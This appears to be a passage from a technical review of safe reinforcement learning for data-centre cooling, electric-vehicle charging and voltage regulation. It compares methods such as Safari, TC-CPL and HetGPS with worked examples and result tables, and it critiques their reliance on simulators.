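Two of the same researchers helped to develop Safari, which uses physical equations to correct risky actions. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, a 2022 conference paper by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, presents the method. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), extends it to several halls and to halls with uneven temperatures.

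Before Safari controls anything, its policy learns to imitate the existing controller. Training reduces the squared difference between the policy's actions and those in the plant's operating log. In a test of imitation without the safety layer, the policy had no breaches until the fourth day, when it started to explore. Its reward levelled off after about 50 days, compared with about 400 for a policy that started from scratch.

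The log also supplies the data for a thermal model, which treats the air in the hall as fully mixed. If cooling air enters at temperature T_in and mass flow f, and the servers give off heat P, the hall settles at

T = T_in + P / (c·f)

where c is a constant fitted to the log, close to the heat capacity of air (about 1 kJ per kilogram per degree). The log contains only safe temperatures, but the equation has the same form at 25°C and at 40°C, so the model can predict temperatures that the hall has never reached. A neural network fitted to the same log predicted unsafe states poorly. Its average error fell below 0.5°C only when the training data included random actions, some of which had overheated the hall.

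Once the policy is in control, the safety layer projects any action that the model predicts will take the hall above 32°C onto the closest permitted action. Suppose the servers give off 100 kW and the policy proposes 5 kg of air a second at 20°C. With c equal to 1, the hall would settle at 20 + 100/5 = 40°C. If 1°C and 1 kg a second count as equal distances, the closest permitted action is about 7.5 kg a second at 18.6°C. The limit here is curved because the airflow is in the denominator.

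Wang and colleagues built three versions of Safari for a hall with fully mixed air. Safari-1 uses the temperature at which the hall settles. Safari-2 calculates how the temperature changes over the 15 minutes until the next decision and checks the average for that period. Safari-3 also allows for a rise in server load during those 15 minutes, using the steepest rise in the log from the same starting load.

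Checking only the average temperature can miss a breach of the limit. Suppose a hall starts at 24°C and approaches 32.8°C with a time constant of 90 seconds. Its average over 15 minutes is 31.9°C, so the action passes the check, even though the hall is above the 32°C limit for more than 11 minutes. Averaging does partly compensate for the model's simplifying assumption that the cooling air reaches its new setpoint at once.

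### Results in a fully mixed hall

The first tests used one EnergyPlus hall with chilled-water cooling and Singapore's weather. The policy trained for 50 simulated days and then ran for a year without further learning. The conventional controller held the hall at a setpoint by adjusting the temperature of the supply air. Safari also competed with three other learning methods:

- reward shaping, which penalised temperatures outside a chosen range;
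- a fallback to maximum cooling after each breach;
- a projection with a linear temperature model.

Safari-2 had five breaches during training, about 1% as many as reward shaping, while Safari-1 and the other two methods had hundreds. Its breaches were also smaller. A quarter of breaches exceeded the limit by at least 14.5°C under reward shaping and by at least 0.81°C under Safari-2. Over the test year, Safari-2 used 26.4% less power than the conventional controller, or 22.7% less with Chicago's weather. In a hall cooled directly by refrigerant, it had 94.5% fewer breaches than reward shaping.

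A harder test used six days of recorded load from a data centre with 4,000 servers. Safari-3's steepest load rises came from four of those days, and the simulation ran repeatedly on the other two.

| Controller | Average power (kW) | Breaches | Excess at the upper quartile of breaches (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 110.7 | – | – |
| Reward shaping | 79.5 | 3,446 | 7.13 |
| Safari-2 | 81.3 | 42 | 1.31 |
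| Safari-3 | 82.2 | 18 | 0.73 |

Safari-3 used 3.4% more power than reward shaping but had 99.5% fewer breaches. The safety layer allowed predicted temperatures up to 32°C, with no margin for error. Lowering its limit to 31°C would probably have prevented most of the remaining breaches but used more energy.

The energy savings are harder to interpret because the learned controllers could adjust airflow as well as temperature, which gave them an extra way to save. Much of the saving also came from the servers' fans, which slow down in the simulator when the supply air is colder. In an earlier experiment with reward shaping, server power fell by more than 20%. The savings would be smaller at a site where server fans respond less to temperature.

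EnergyPlus calculates the hall's temperature with the same heat balance as Safari-2 and Safari-3, which makes the safety result less impressive. The simulator differed by also including lighting, delays in the cooling equipment and, in the harder test, load changes every minute, and the tests showed that Safari could cope with these differences. Each simulated hall had only one temperature, so the tests could not cover the effects of uneven air mixing.

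### Temperatures at individual racks

The average air temperature across a room can be acceptable even when one rack is too hot. If nine racks receive air at 24°C and a tenth receives air at 36°C, the average is 25.2°C, well within the recommended range.

Wang and colleagues designed Safari-4 to predict temperatures at separate points. They simulated a hall with 299 servers using computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which calculates airflow and temperature in many small cells, in this case almost 400,000. CFD is too slow to check each action before it takes effect, so they built a compressed model from 96 CFD runs. The model describes the temperatures in the hall as an average pattern plus varying amounts of five other patterns, and predicts those amounts from the cooling settings and server load. Its average error on 36 other CFD runs was about 0.5°C.

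In this test, exhaust air could be no more than 20°C hotter than supply air. During a month of training, the more accurate version of Safari-4 almost always met this limit. The policy then used about 14% less power than a PID controller. A learner with no safety measures saved only about one percentage point more, so the correction added little to energy use. But the limit does not cap the inlet temperature, so air that enters at 35°C and leaves at 54°C would meet it.

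The compressed model was fitted to the same CFD simulation that served as the test hall, so the result shows that compression lost little accuracy, but not that the simulation matches a real hall. Wang and colleagues tested each version of Safari only in the simulator that its safety layer resembled. Running Safari-2 in the CFD hall would have been more informative, because its assumption of fully mixed air would have been wrong there.

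Ullah and colleagues describe another alternative to a room average, a 2023 method by Cao and colleagues. It combines a measure of temperature compliance at each rack with a Lyapunov function, a number that grows as a system moves away from its desired state. If no action may increase this number, the system cannot drift steadily towards danger.

Depending on how the function combines the racks, an action can pass even though it makes one rack hotter. Suppose the function adds up the squares of each rack's excess over 27°C. With one rack at 30°C and another at 28°C, the total is 9 + 1 = 10. An action that brings both to 29°C would pass because it lowers the total to 4 + 4 = 8, but it heats the second rack by 1°C. An operator who cares about every rack would need a separate limit for each.

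Ullah and colleagues report no energy savings or breach counts for the Lyapunov-based method and do not describe its test hall. They classify both this method and Safari as lacking validation beyond simulation. The rack-level measure is a clear improvement in what the controller tries to protect, but readers cannot judge from their account how well the controller protects it.

### SafeCool and learned models of risk

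*SafeCool* uses model-based RL, in which the controller plans with a model of the plant. One model predicts the next state, and another estimates the harm an action could do. MPC and the risk estimates are meant to keep actions safe and steer exploration away from danger. The method also aims to learn from fewer trials, which matters for safety because any trial on a live plant could breach a limit.

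In Safari's experiments, a neural network trained only on safe operation was inaccurate in unsafe states, and a learned risk model could have the same weakness. The risk model would need examples of overheating or some built-in physical knowledge. If both models learn from the same simulator used to test them, a good result shows only that they have learned that simulator, and they may still fail to identify dangerous conditions in a real hall.

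### Liquid cooling and sudden loads

Some recent studies still rely only on a penalty in the reward to enforce safety. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) also uses EnergyPlus and combines power use and a temperature penalty in one reward. The controllers kept the simulated data centre within its temperature range while outdoor temperatures varied from below −10°C to above 35°C. There is no separate safety layer, so staying within that range depends entirely on what the policy learned in the simulator.

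*Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) proposes a safety layer that solves a quadratic program with thermodynamic models. Data collected during exploration would then improve the models of fans, pumps and cooling towers, and could correct errors that remain after the first calibration. However, an effective safety layer keeps the plant out of dangerous states, so the new data would still contain few examples of them.

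*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) points out that most studies treat the data centre as one thermal zone or work at the level of the whole building. They rarely model liquid-cooling loops in detail. These loops can warm up quickly. If a cabinet's loop holds 50 kg of water, 2 kg a second flows through it, and the servers' load jumps by 100 kW, the water leaving the cabinet becomes about 12°C hotter, mostly within the first minute. A supervisory controller that acts every 15 minutes would be far too slow to prevent this.

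AI training makes sudden jumps in load more likely because many chips start and stop together. According to research cited by Ullah and colleagues, the resulting power swings could threaten grid equipment. They also list AI loads among the gaps in current control studies. Safari-3's allowance for load rises would need new data for an AI training site. Its existing data covered four days at one-minute intervals, with the load averaged across thousands of servers, which smooths out sudden jumps at a single cabinet.

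Naug and colleagues simulate liquid cooling in detail. Their learned controllers directed coolant to busy servers, while the conventional controller wasted it on idle ones. However, they trained and tested the learned controllers on the same plant model.

*Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that even with explicit planning through model predictive control (MPC), a small prediction error can immediately break service limits when an operator reduces cooling to help the grid.

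*DataCenterGym* (Pathak, Biswas and Roy, 2026) simulates each data centre with a single temperature, which depends on server heat, heat loss to the outside and active cooling. Its model predictive control (MPC) method, which does not use RL, appears to predict temperatures with the simulator's own equations. MPC can also change the cooling setpoints, while the simpler scheduling rules in the comparison work with fixed ones. Part of its advantage may therefore come from having an exact temperature model and control over the setpoints. It would not have an exact model at a real site.

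### The case for a calibrated simulator

Researchers defend simulation on the grounds that a learner needs experience of overheating to know how to avoid it, and no operator will let it overheat a working hall. Under reward shaping, the simulated hall sometimes exceeded its 32°C limit by more than 15°C, even with a target of 21°C. Wang and colleagues cite a building controller that needed 500,000 interactions to learn, which would take more than 14 years at one every 15 minutes. On this view, a calibrated thermal model is the only place where a controller can enter dangerous states freely and where researchers can repeat the same emergency with a different safety layer.

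Models can also be calibrated accurately, and Ullah and colleagues cite an automated method that brought them to within a degree of measurements in production halls. But production halls are rarely in dangerous states, so agreement at 24°C is weak evidence that a model is accurate at 38°C, when server fans may run faster and exhaust air may leak back to the inlets. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025), which uses offline RL, lists the lack of reliable simulators among the obstacles to improving real cooling systems.

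Training in a simulator is justified, but a simulator that shares its equations with the safety layer is a poor final test. Researchers could make the test harder without endangering any servers by simulating the hall with different equations from those in the safety layer, then adding biased sensors, partly blocked airflow and sudden load jumps.

Even then, Wang and colleagues doubt that their method could rule out every breach, because the servers' future load is uncertain. They suggest a standby cooling unit that blows cold air into the hot zone when monitoring (every second, for example) detects that the temperature is close to unsafe. The unit would respond to the measured temperature, so it would still work if the thermal model were wrong.

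## Simulation experiments in electric vehicle charging

Driver behaviour is the hard thing to simulate in charging, as the movement of air and heat through a hall is in cooling. Charging studies differ considerably in how much information they give the controller about each driver, and this affects how far their results apply to a real site.

### From one battery to shared equipment

Early safe-RL work on charging used constraints to protect the driver. In *Constrained EV Charging Scheduling Based on Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wan and He (2020) used CPO to train a policy for charging a single car, with the constraint that its battery be full at departure. In their comparison of a dozen RL charging methods, Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues list this one as using the car's battery level but not its departure time, and as having no transformer limit.

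A battery limit may be enough for one car, which seldom overloads anything, but fifty cars can overload the transformer in the evening even if they all leave fully charged. *Network-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Optimal EV Charging Control*, by Wu, Scaglione and colleagues, therefore adds power-line limits to the problem. It groups cars by the hours of charging each still needs and the hours it has to spare. A car that needs three hours of charging and leaves in five has two to spare. The policy chooses the total charging power at each station, and a small optimisation then determines which cars charge. The size of the problem depends on the number of groups, so adding cars does not enlarge it.

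Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues designed their method to make the transformer limit a constraint. None of the other methods in their comparison does this, although two penalise transformer overload or ageing in the reward.

### Pricing transformer overload

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues call their method TC-CPL (Transformer-Constrained Charging Policy Learning). It has two Lagrange multipliers, one on transformer overload and one on poor service to drivers, and a proportional-integral rule adjusts both during training. The policy changes the commands of the site's existing Round-Robin rule, which ignores the transformers and charges just enough cars in turn to match the electricity the operator has bought.

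TC-CPL was tested on two sites in the EV2Gym simulator, with a charging decision every 15 minutes. The larger site is a Dutch district with 600 ports, 122 substations and about 1,000 charging sessions a day. The smaller has 20 ports on one 42 kW transformer, which also supplies households. The 20 ports could together draw 222 kW, and requests to reduce demand can cut the transformer's limit to as little as 20 kW. Five policies were trained for each site, and all were tested on the same 100 days.

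| | District, Round-Robin | District, TC-CPL | One transformer, Round-Robin | One transformer, TC-CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload (kWh a day) | 3.59 | 0.0017 | 1.86 | 0.0014 |
| Days with any overload | 77% | 0.4% | 49% | 0.6% |
| Worst excess (kW) | 34.2 | 3.2 | 19.3 | 1.6 |
| Tracking error (kWh a day) | 3,411 | 2,494 | 100.0 | 122.2 |
| Energy delivered (kWh a day) | 9,891 | 11,510 | 122.7 | 122.4 |
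| Mean satisfaction | 0.959 | 0.989 | 0.974 | 0.985 |
| Cars leaving with under 80% of the expected level | 6.2% | 1.8% | 5.2% | 2.1% |

The tracking error is the gap between the electricity bought and used. In the district simulation, TC-CPL reduced this error by 27% while almost eliminating overload.

The thousandfold improvement is real, but it starts from a low level of overload, since the district's transformer limits seldom restricted anyone. Under Round-Robin, substations exceeded their limits in about two quarter-hours a day, out of more than 11,000 when each substation is counted separately. TC-CPL had two such quarter-hours in 500 simulated days, and one of them accounts for nearly all its remaining overload.

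The single transformer is a harder test. Round-Robin exceeded the limit in 1.6% of quarter-hours there, once by almost half the transformer's rating. TC-CPL again removed nearly all the overload, but its tracking error was 22% higher than Round-Robin's. That percentage understates the difference because much of the error was unavoidable. The operator had bought about 1.8 times the energy the cars needed, so no controller could have followed the purchased profile closely. Even a schedule calculated with full knowledge of the day missed it by 94.2 kWh. Round-Robin's error was 5.8 kWh larger than that schedule's, and TC-CPL's was 28 kWh larger.

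### Whether the multipliers had to be learned

In the district simulation, a version with hand-set multipliers did as well as the self-tuning one. It left 0.0019 kWh of overload a day and had a mean satisfaction of 0.988, although Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues had not tuned the multipliers. They conclude that the safety gain comes from a high enough penalty on overload, provided the policy can avoid it.

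On the single transformer, the same hand-set values made the policy too cautious, and self-tuning raised satisfaction by 0.011 at a similar level of overload. But a short search found that fixing the multipliers at self-tuning's starting values served drivers even better. Raising only the service multiplier from 5 to 50 then increased overload to about 1 kWh a day, so a designer who guesses the multipliers may choose poor values. Self-tuning used the same setting for both sites.

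Giving the policy the transformer's limit and household load mattered more. When Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues withheld them, the policy delivered about half as much energy. Starting from Round-Robin's commands and records brought no measurable benefit.

### A simple rule with a filter

A filter can also keep Round-Robin within the transformer's limit. If the households leave 15 kW of capacity and the charging commands total 20 kW, the filter cuts every command by a quarter. On the single transformer, this removed all of Round-Robin's overload and reduced the energy delivered by 1.9%. The tracking error was 102.3 kWh a day, still well below TC-CPL's, and satisfaction was 0.971.

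An operator with a live measurement of household load could therefore protect that transformer without any learning. The learned policy improves service, with satisfaction of 0.985 in the main test. The case for learning looks stronger for the district, where TC-CPL delivered 16% more energy than Round-Robin, but Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues tested the filter only on the single transformer.

The filter is exact only when it has real-time data on household load. TC-CPL without a filter also depends on accurate, timely data. When port data arrived 15 minutes late, the policy overloaded the single transformer on 22.6% of days, up from 0.6%. When one port in ten showed the wrong status, the worst excess, averaged across policies, rose from 0.5 kW to 8.5 kW. If the policy wrongly treats a port as full or empty, that port gets its Round-Robin command with no correction for the transformer. Understating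 household load by a fifth had a smaller effect, with overloads on 4.4% of days. In all these tests, the average overload was at most a tenth of Round-Robin's.

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues advise against using TC-CPL without reliable port and load data, and against using it without the filter where even small overloads are unacceptable. They also say that training should be done in a simulator. Early in training on the single transformer, the learner caused more overload than Round-Robin did.

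### A learned limit on how far a filter may go

HetGPS, which Wang and colleagues published in 2026, protects voltage. In their simulation of an Australian feeder, every household has an electric car that can charge or feed power back. Each hour, the policy proposes an action for each car between −1 (full discharge) and 1 (full charge). A filter then works in three steps:

1. A linear model of the feeder adds the effect of the proposed actions to the last measured voltages. If every household's connection point stays between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u., the actions pass unchanged.
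2. If not, the filter sets a cap on how much it may change any car's action. The cap depends on how far voltages are likely to leave the band, which the filter estimates with both the linear model and a neural network. It uses the worse estimate, after setting aside the worst 5% of connection points.
3. The linear model decides which way to change each action and in what proportion.

The cap on how much the filter can cut a proposal rises from 0.20 when the estimated excess is 0.005 p.u. or less to 0.35 when it is 0.080 p.u. or more. At 0.030 p.u. the cap is 0.25, so the filter could cut a proposal of 0.80 to no lower than 0.55.

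The neural network sets how strongly the filter may act, and the direction of the correction comes from physics. Wang and colleagues chose this split after testing the alternatives. With the same cap of 0.3 on the smallest network, 1.58% of measurements were outside the band when corrections followed the physical direction, compared with 7.10% when a learned model adjusted the direction.

The simulations tested the filter on five networks of increasing size, each over 100 days with three separately trained policies. The table shows the percentage of hourly voltages outside the band, counting each household's connection point separately.

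| Cars | No filter | Fixed cap of 0.35 | Adaptive cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.74% | 2.68% | 3.44% |
| 664 | 6.95% | 1.94% | 1.95% |
| 1,236 | 6.38% | 1.51% | 1.50% |
| 2,239 | 5.03% | 0.80% | 0.89% |
| 3,218 | 3.93% | 0.98% | 0.52% |

The fixed cap achieves most of the improvement too, so most of it comes from the physical correction. The adaptive cap had clearly fewer violations than the fixed cap only on the largest network, where the fixed cap's results varied widely between training runs. It had more violations on the smallest network. The adaptive cap earned a higher reward than the fixed cap on all five networks, since it interferes less when the risk is low.

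### Why violations remain

With 3,218 households, a violation rate of 0.52% means about 400 household-hours a day outside the voltage band. The cap itself is probably the main reason for these violations. Wang and colleagues tried three fixed caps on the smallest network. Violations fell from 3.81% with a cap of 0.2 to 1.58% with 0.3 and 0.01% with 0.5, while the cost per car (the negative of the reward) rose from 98 to 152. The filter could therefore have prevented nearly all violations on that network, but with a higher cost per car.

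Another cause is that the departure rules override the filter. If a car must charge at close to full power to reach its target in time, these rules make it do so even if the filter has just reduced its charging, which leaves the neighbours with low voltage.

The filter's calculation is also approximate. It corrects one connection point at a time and stops after ten passes, even if some voltages are still outside the band. It starts from voltages that are an hour old and leaves no margin for model error. The linear model overstates the effect of charging. Wang and colleagues scale it down when checking for danger but not when calculating the correction, so a correction can be too small if the voltage is already below the band.

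Wang and colleagues also trained another set of policies to compare learning methods. Without any voltage filter, these policies broke the limits in only 0.001% to 0.058% of measurements on the same five networks, and their rewards were close to those of the filtered policies. On the largest network, the unfiltered set scored −108.5 per car with 0.001% violations, and the filtered set scored −107.9 with 0.52%. Wang and colleagues say that the two comparisons address different questions and use separately trained policies. Still, the difference between the sets of policies was larger than the effect of the filter. The filter clearly helps policies that break the limits more often, but these tests do not show how much it would help policies that already do so rarely.

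The filter's benefit carried over to larger networks. After the filter was rebuilt for the new feeder, a policy trained with 1,236 cars had a violation rate of 0.57% on the network with 3,218 cars. After 25 more days of training on that network, the policy's reward improved but its violation rate rose to 2.04%. An operator who lets a policy adapt to a new site would need to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

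### When departure times are known

A controller that knows when each car will leave can guarantee the driver's charge more directly. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boundary for Spatio-Temporal Vehicle-to-Grid Scheduling*, turn the deadline into a minimum charging power for each hour:

minimum = max(0, energy still needed − hours left after this one × maximum hourly charge)

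For example, a car that arrives with a 20% charge, needs 80% by departure and can gain 20 percentage points an hour must charge for three hours at full power. The minimum is therefore zero until three hours before departure. If the car has not charged by then, the minimum for the next hour becomes 60 − 2 × 20 = 20 points, which is full power.

A learned policy sets the stations' total power and the generators' output, and a numerical solver then finds voltages that satisfy the power-flow equations. In simulations of three grids, this method gave every car its required charge, while four other safe-RL methods did so for between 66% and 92% of cars. Model predictive control (MPC) also gave every car its required charge and found cheaper schedules, but it took 52 to 319 times as long. The learned policy's combined cost of generation and charging was 7% to 13% higher than MPC's.

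The test made drivers' charging needs easy to meet. One car arrived at each station every hour, stayed exactly eight hours and had the same battery and needs as the rest, so deadlines were evenly spread. If ten commuters arrived at six and all left at seven the next morning, their minimum charging rates could all reach full power in the same three hours, and the formula does not check whether the grid can supply them together. The grid constraints were not met perfectly. A power-balance error of 0.41 remained on the largest grid, compared with 0.002 or less on the others. The cars also never discharged, although the study is about vehicle-to-grid scheduling.

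Known departure times are a more realistic assumption for buses, because they run to a timetable. In *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL*, Qi, Lei and colleagues (2025) simulated a depot in Guelph, Canada, with half as many chargers as buses. The time each bus takes to complete its route is random. As a safety limit, no battery may fall below 20% of its capacity (48 kWh).

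Qi and colleagues report the percentage of days on which at least one bus uses some of the reserve. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Method | 6 buses | 20 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation using forecasts | 16.8% | 17.4% |
| RL with a fixed penalty | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| RL with learned multipliers | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With learned multipliers, operating costs were within 1% of those of an optimiser that knew prices, sunshine and travel times in advance. The learned multipliers also clearly beat a fixed penalty that Qi and colleagues chose by search, but on the Dutch district they did not clearly beat hand-set multipliers. A likely explanation is that the fixed penalty was too low to protect the reserve, whereas the district's hand-set multipliers were high enough.

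The averages hide some variation between runs. For the larger fleet, one run had breaches on 3.2% of days and the others on at most 0.2%. Each run covered a different third of the year, so the season may explain part of the difference. Breaches can also be minor, since a bus that dips slightly into its reserve can still finish its route.

Ou, Razzaque and colleagues (2026), in *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction*, trained a policy to charge cars when electricity is clean. At a simulated workplace with 25 ports, the policy kept transformer overload below 7 kWh, compared with up to 1,093 kWh when every car charged as fast as possible. Almost any controller would look safe against that baseline, because it ignores the transformer. Round-Robin with a filter would be a much more demanding comparison.

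### Who bears the cost of safety

When a controller protects a transformer or a feeder, some drivers leave with less charge, and a fleet average can hide them.

TC-CPL's mean satisfaction on the district was 0.989, but 1.8% of cars, or around 19 a day, left with less than 80% of the expected level. On the single transformer, 9.0% of cars left with less than 95%, compared with 1.2% when every car charged as fast as possible. Roughly eight drivers in a hundred therefore gave up some charge to keep the transformer within its limit, though most of them lost little. Round-Robin left more drivers badly short of charge and also overloaded the transformer.

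The satisfaction score also overstates service quality because it includes the charge a car already had on arrival. On the single transformer, a CPO policy that delivered only a tenth as much energy as TC-CPL still scored 0.69. The share of requested energy that never reached the cars is more informative. On the single transformer, it was 5.9% with TC-CPL and 6.8% with Round-Robin. On the district, it was 4.5% with TC-CPL and 18.0% with Round-Robin.

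TC-CPL has no information about when drivers will leave, so it cannot distinguish a driver with an hour to spare from one who is staying all night. Drivers who stop briefly are probably the most likely to leave without enough charge. Asking for departure times would help them, but it would also reward drivers who lie. Yan and colleagues give spare capacity to the most urgent cars, so a driver who falsely claimed to be leaving early would charge first.

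The HetGPS filter changes each car's action in proportion to its effect on the voltage that needs correcting. If one car's charging lowers that voltage twice as much as another's, the filter cuts it twice as much. Cars with larger effects tend to be far from the substation or to have powerful chargers. The cap limits what any one household can lose in an hour, so it has some value as a fairness rule, although Wang and colleagues introduced it for another reason. Filtering made the average result per car 12% to 21% worse across the five networks, and results probably worsened more for cars at the end of the line.

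HetGPS's departure success rate of at least 99% also relies on a lenient definition of success. A car counts as successful if it leaves with a charge within 10 percentage points of its target, so a car that leaves at 70% when its driver asked for 80% still counts.

A site operator could limit the share of drivers who leave with far too little charge, as well as the fleet's average shortfall. TC-CPL could include such a limit in training, because the simulator records each car's final charge even though the policy is not given it. After deployment, the operator would need drivers to report their charging needs or cars to share their battery levels.

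### Departures, hourly steps and balanced phases

The simplification that matters most for drivers is the assumption that departure times are known exactly. Both HetGPS and Yan and colleagues' method depend on it. If the car in the example above starts charging three hours before its stated departure and the driver returns an hour early, it leaves with 60% charge instead of 80%. Caltech's drivers often made errors of this kind, but the assumption is much safer for buses.

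Hourly time steps can hide short overloads and voltage dips. If ten cars, each drawing 7 kW, all start charging at half past six, the average load from six to seven is 35 kW, but the feeder carries 70 kW for the second half of that hour. The voltage drop along the line is then about twice the drop calculated from the hourly average. Quarter-hour steps, as in TC-CPL's tests, make this error much smaller.

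The assumption of balanced phases may be the most serious one for voltage. HetGPS's simulator treats the three phases of the supply as equally loaded, but many home chargers use only one. Twelve 7 kW chargers spread evenly put 28 kW on each phase. If six of them share a phase, it carries 42 kW, and the voltage drop for homes on that phase is at least 50% larger. A balanced model gives the same voltage in both cases, so the difference would affect neither the filter nor the violation count.

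Wang and colleagues also strengthened their feeder. They cut the resistance and reactance of its lines to 30% of the original values and quadrupled its transformer capacity, because the long low-voltage cables could not have supported a car at every house. Their violation rates therefore apply to a much stronger grid than the real one. On the original cables, the same charging would change the voltage about three times as much, and the filter would have to reduce charging much more or leave many more homes outside the voltage band.

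## Simulation experiments in voltage regulation

The main argument for using reinforcement learning in voltage control is that a learner only needs to observe the results of its actions, without the accurate grid model that an optimiser requires. Utilities often lack such a model of their distribution grids, which can have millions of connection points. However, most researchers get those results from a simulator, which has to contain such a model.

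### Switching taps and capacitors

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Off-policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Volt-VAR Control*, trained a policy to set tap changers, voltage regulators and capacitor banks once an hour. The reward was the negative of the sum of the cost of line losses and $0.10 for each switching step. The safety cost was the number of nodes outside the voltage limits, with a budget of zero and a learned Lagrange multiplier.

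The number of possible settings grows quickly with the number of devices. The largest feeder, with 123 nodes, had four devices with 11 positions each and four on/off capacitors, which gives 234,256 combinations. The policy chooses a position for each device separately, so its network needs only 52 outputs.

The method is off-policy, so it can learn from stored experience, including a utility's own records. On a 4-node feeder, it needed about 10,000 hourly samples, while CPO needed about 500,000. Collecting these samples on a live feeder would take about 14 months for the method and 57 years for CPO.

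Wang and colleagues used a year of London smart-meter data and kept ten weeks for testing. The table shows average violations per test week, where one violation is one node outside the limits for one hour.

| Controller | 4-node feeder | 34-node feeder | 123-node feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, no voltage penalty | 1,020 | 1,815 | 341 |
| RL, fixed penalty of $0.10 | 69 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| RL, fixed penalty of $1 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0 |
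| CPO | 9.6 | 27.3 | 1.1 |
| RL, learned multiplier | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Optimiser, one hour at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner without a penalty constantly broke the limits, so the limits restrict how much a learner can save, unlike those on PowerZooJax's 141-bus feeder. A fixed penalty of $1 was almost as safe as the learned multiplier, but it led to operating costs that were 1% to 7% higher. The remaining violations under the learned multiplier averaged much less than 0.01 p.u.

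The one-hour optimiser never broke a limit, but it cannot account for how a tap change now affects later hours. On the 123-node feeder, the learned policy's operating cost was 14% lower than the one-hour optimiser's. A model predictive controller that planned 24 hours ahead had an operating cost about 3% lower than the learned policy's on the 4-node feeder, but on the larger feeders it could not solve a single step in four hours. Both optimisers were given the exact future load. The results therefore favour learning because it is fast and needs no network model, but they show no safety advantage.

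That independence applies only after training. Training used simulated power flows and started from random weights and a multiplier of zero, so violations carried no penalty at first.

### A condition that makes voltage settle

Solar inverters can respond much faster than tap changers, and several fast controllers on one feeder can drive each other into oscillation. Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, looked for a condition that guarantees that voltage returns to its permitted band, whatever else the policy learns. They start from a linear model of the feeder:

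v = X q + v_env

Here v lists the squared voltage at each node, q lists the reactive power each inverter supplies, and v_env is the part of v that depends on loads, solar output and the substation. Entry Xᵢⱼ is twice the total reactance of the lines that nodes i and j share on their paths to the substation. The model ignores line losses. If every line has positive reactance, X is positive definite, meaning uᵀXu > 0 for every nonzero vector u.

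Each inverter measures only its own voltage and changes its reactive power at the rate uᵢ = gᵢ(vᵢ). The learner can shape gᵢ, but the function must be zero inside the band and strictly decreasing outside it, and its magnitude must grow without limit as the voltage moves further away. An inverter therefore absorbs reactive power faster the further its voltage is above the band.

The proof uses the Lyapunov function V = ½ uᵀXu. While v_env is constant, the voltages change at the rate Xu, and differentiating V gives

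dV/dt = Σ gᵢ′(vᵢ) · (dvᵢ/dt)²

The squares cannot be negative and the slopes gᵢ′ cannot be positive, so V cannot rise. It falls until every u is zero, which happens only when every voltage is inside the band.

The condition does not depend on the values in X, so the designer can meet it without line data. It also holds throughout training, because every policy the learner can try has the required shape.

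### Limits on the slope

Real inverters act in steps, and *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022) extends the proof to this case. The response must still decrease with voltage, and its slope must also stay below a limit that becomes stricter as the time between measurements grows.

An inverter has a target of exactly 1.00 p.u. on a feeder where each Mvar changes its voltage by 0.02 p.u. If it changes its output by k Mvar per p.u. of error, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.02k, so the voltage settles only when k is between 0 and 100. With k = 25, the error halves at each step. With k = 75, it also halves in size but changes sign. With k = 125, an error of 0.020 becomes −0.030 and then 0.045, and the swings keep growing.

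For several inverters, *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) gives a uniform slope limit of 2/λ_max(X), where λ_max(X), the largest eigenvalue of X, measures the feeder's strongest combined response. This limit depends on the line data. If the utility reconnects the inverter in the example through a longer route that doubles its effect on voltage to 0.04 p.u. per Mvar, the limit falls from 100 to 50, and the previously safe slope of 75 becomes unstable. Acting on measurements that are one step old also halves the limit.

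A small neural network can satisfy both conditions by construction. It adds up units (ReLUs), each of which outputs zero until the voltage passes a threshold and then rises linearly. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) uses such a network for grid frequency, and constrains the weights and thresholds to keep the response monotone. If the thresholds are 1.05, 1.06 and 1.08 p.u. and the weights are 20, 30 and −15, the slope is 20 after the first threshold, 50 after the second and 35 after the third. Each slope is the running total of the weights, so the curve keeps rising as long as every total is positive, and it respects the slope limit if no total exceeds it. The inverter absorbs reactive power at the rate the curve gives, and a mirrored set of units handles low voltage.

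In Shi and colleagues' simulations, the learned response reduced a combined measure of voltage deviations and control effort by over 30% compared with a linear one, and returned the voltage to the band in about a third less time. Feng and colleagues found average improvements of 26.7% and 23.6% in tests that included three-phase feeders. Standard RL without the condition often failed to stabilise the voltage.

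The condition can be stricter than necessary. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) relaxes it for inverters that can communicate, requiring their combined response to be monotone rather than each inverter's individual response.

### Returning to the band and staying in it

Shi and colleagues define stability as convergence to the permitted voltage band. This definition does not limit how long convergence takes or how far the voltage can stray from the band, so a stable controller can still break the voltage limit, as Tabas and Zhang warned.

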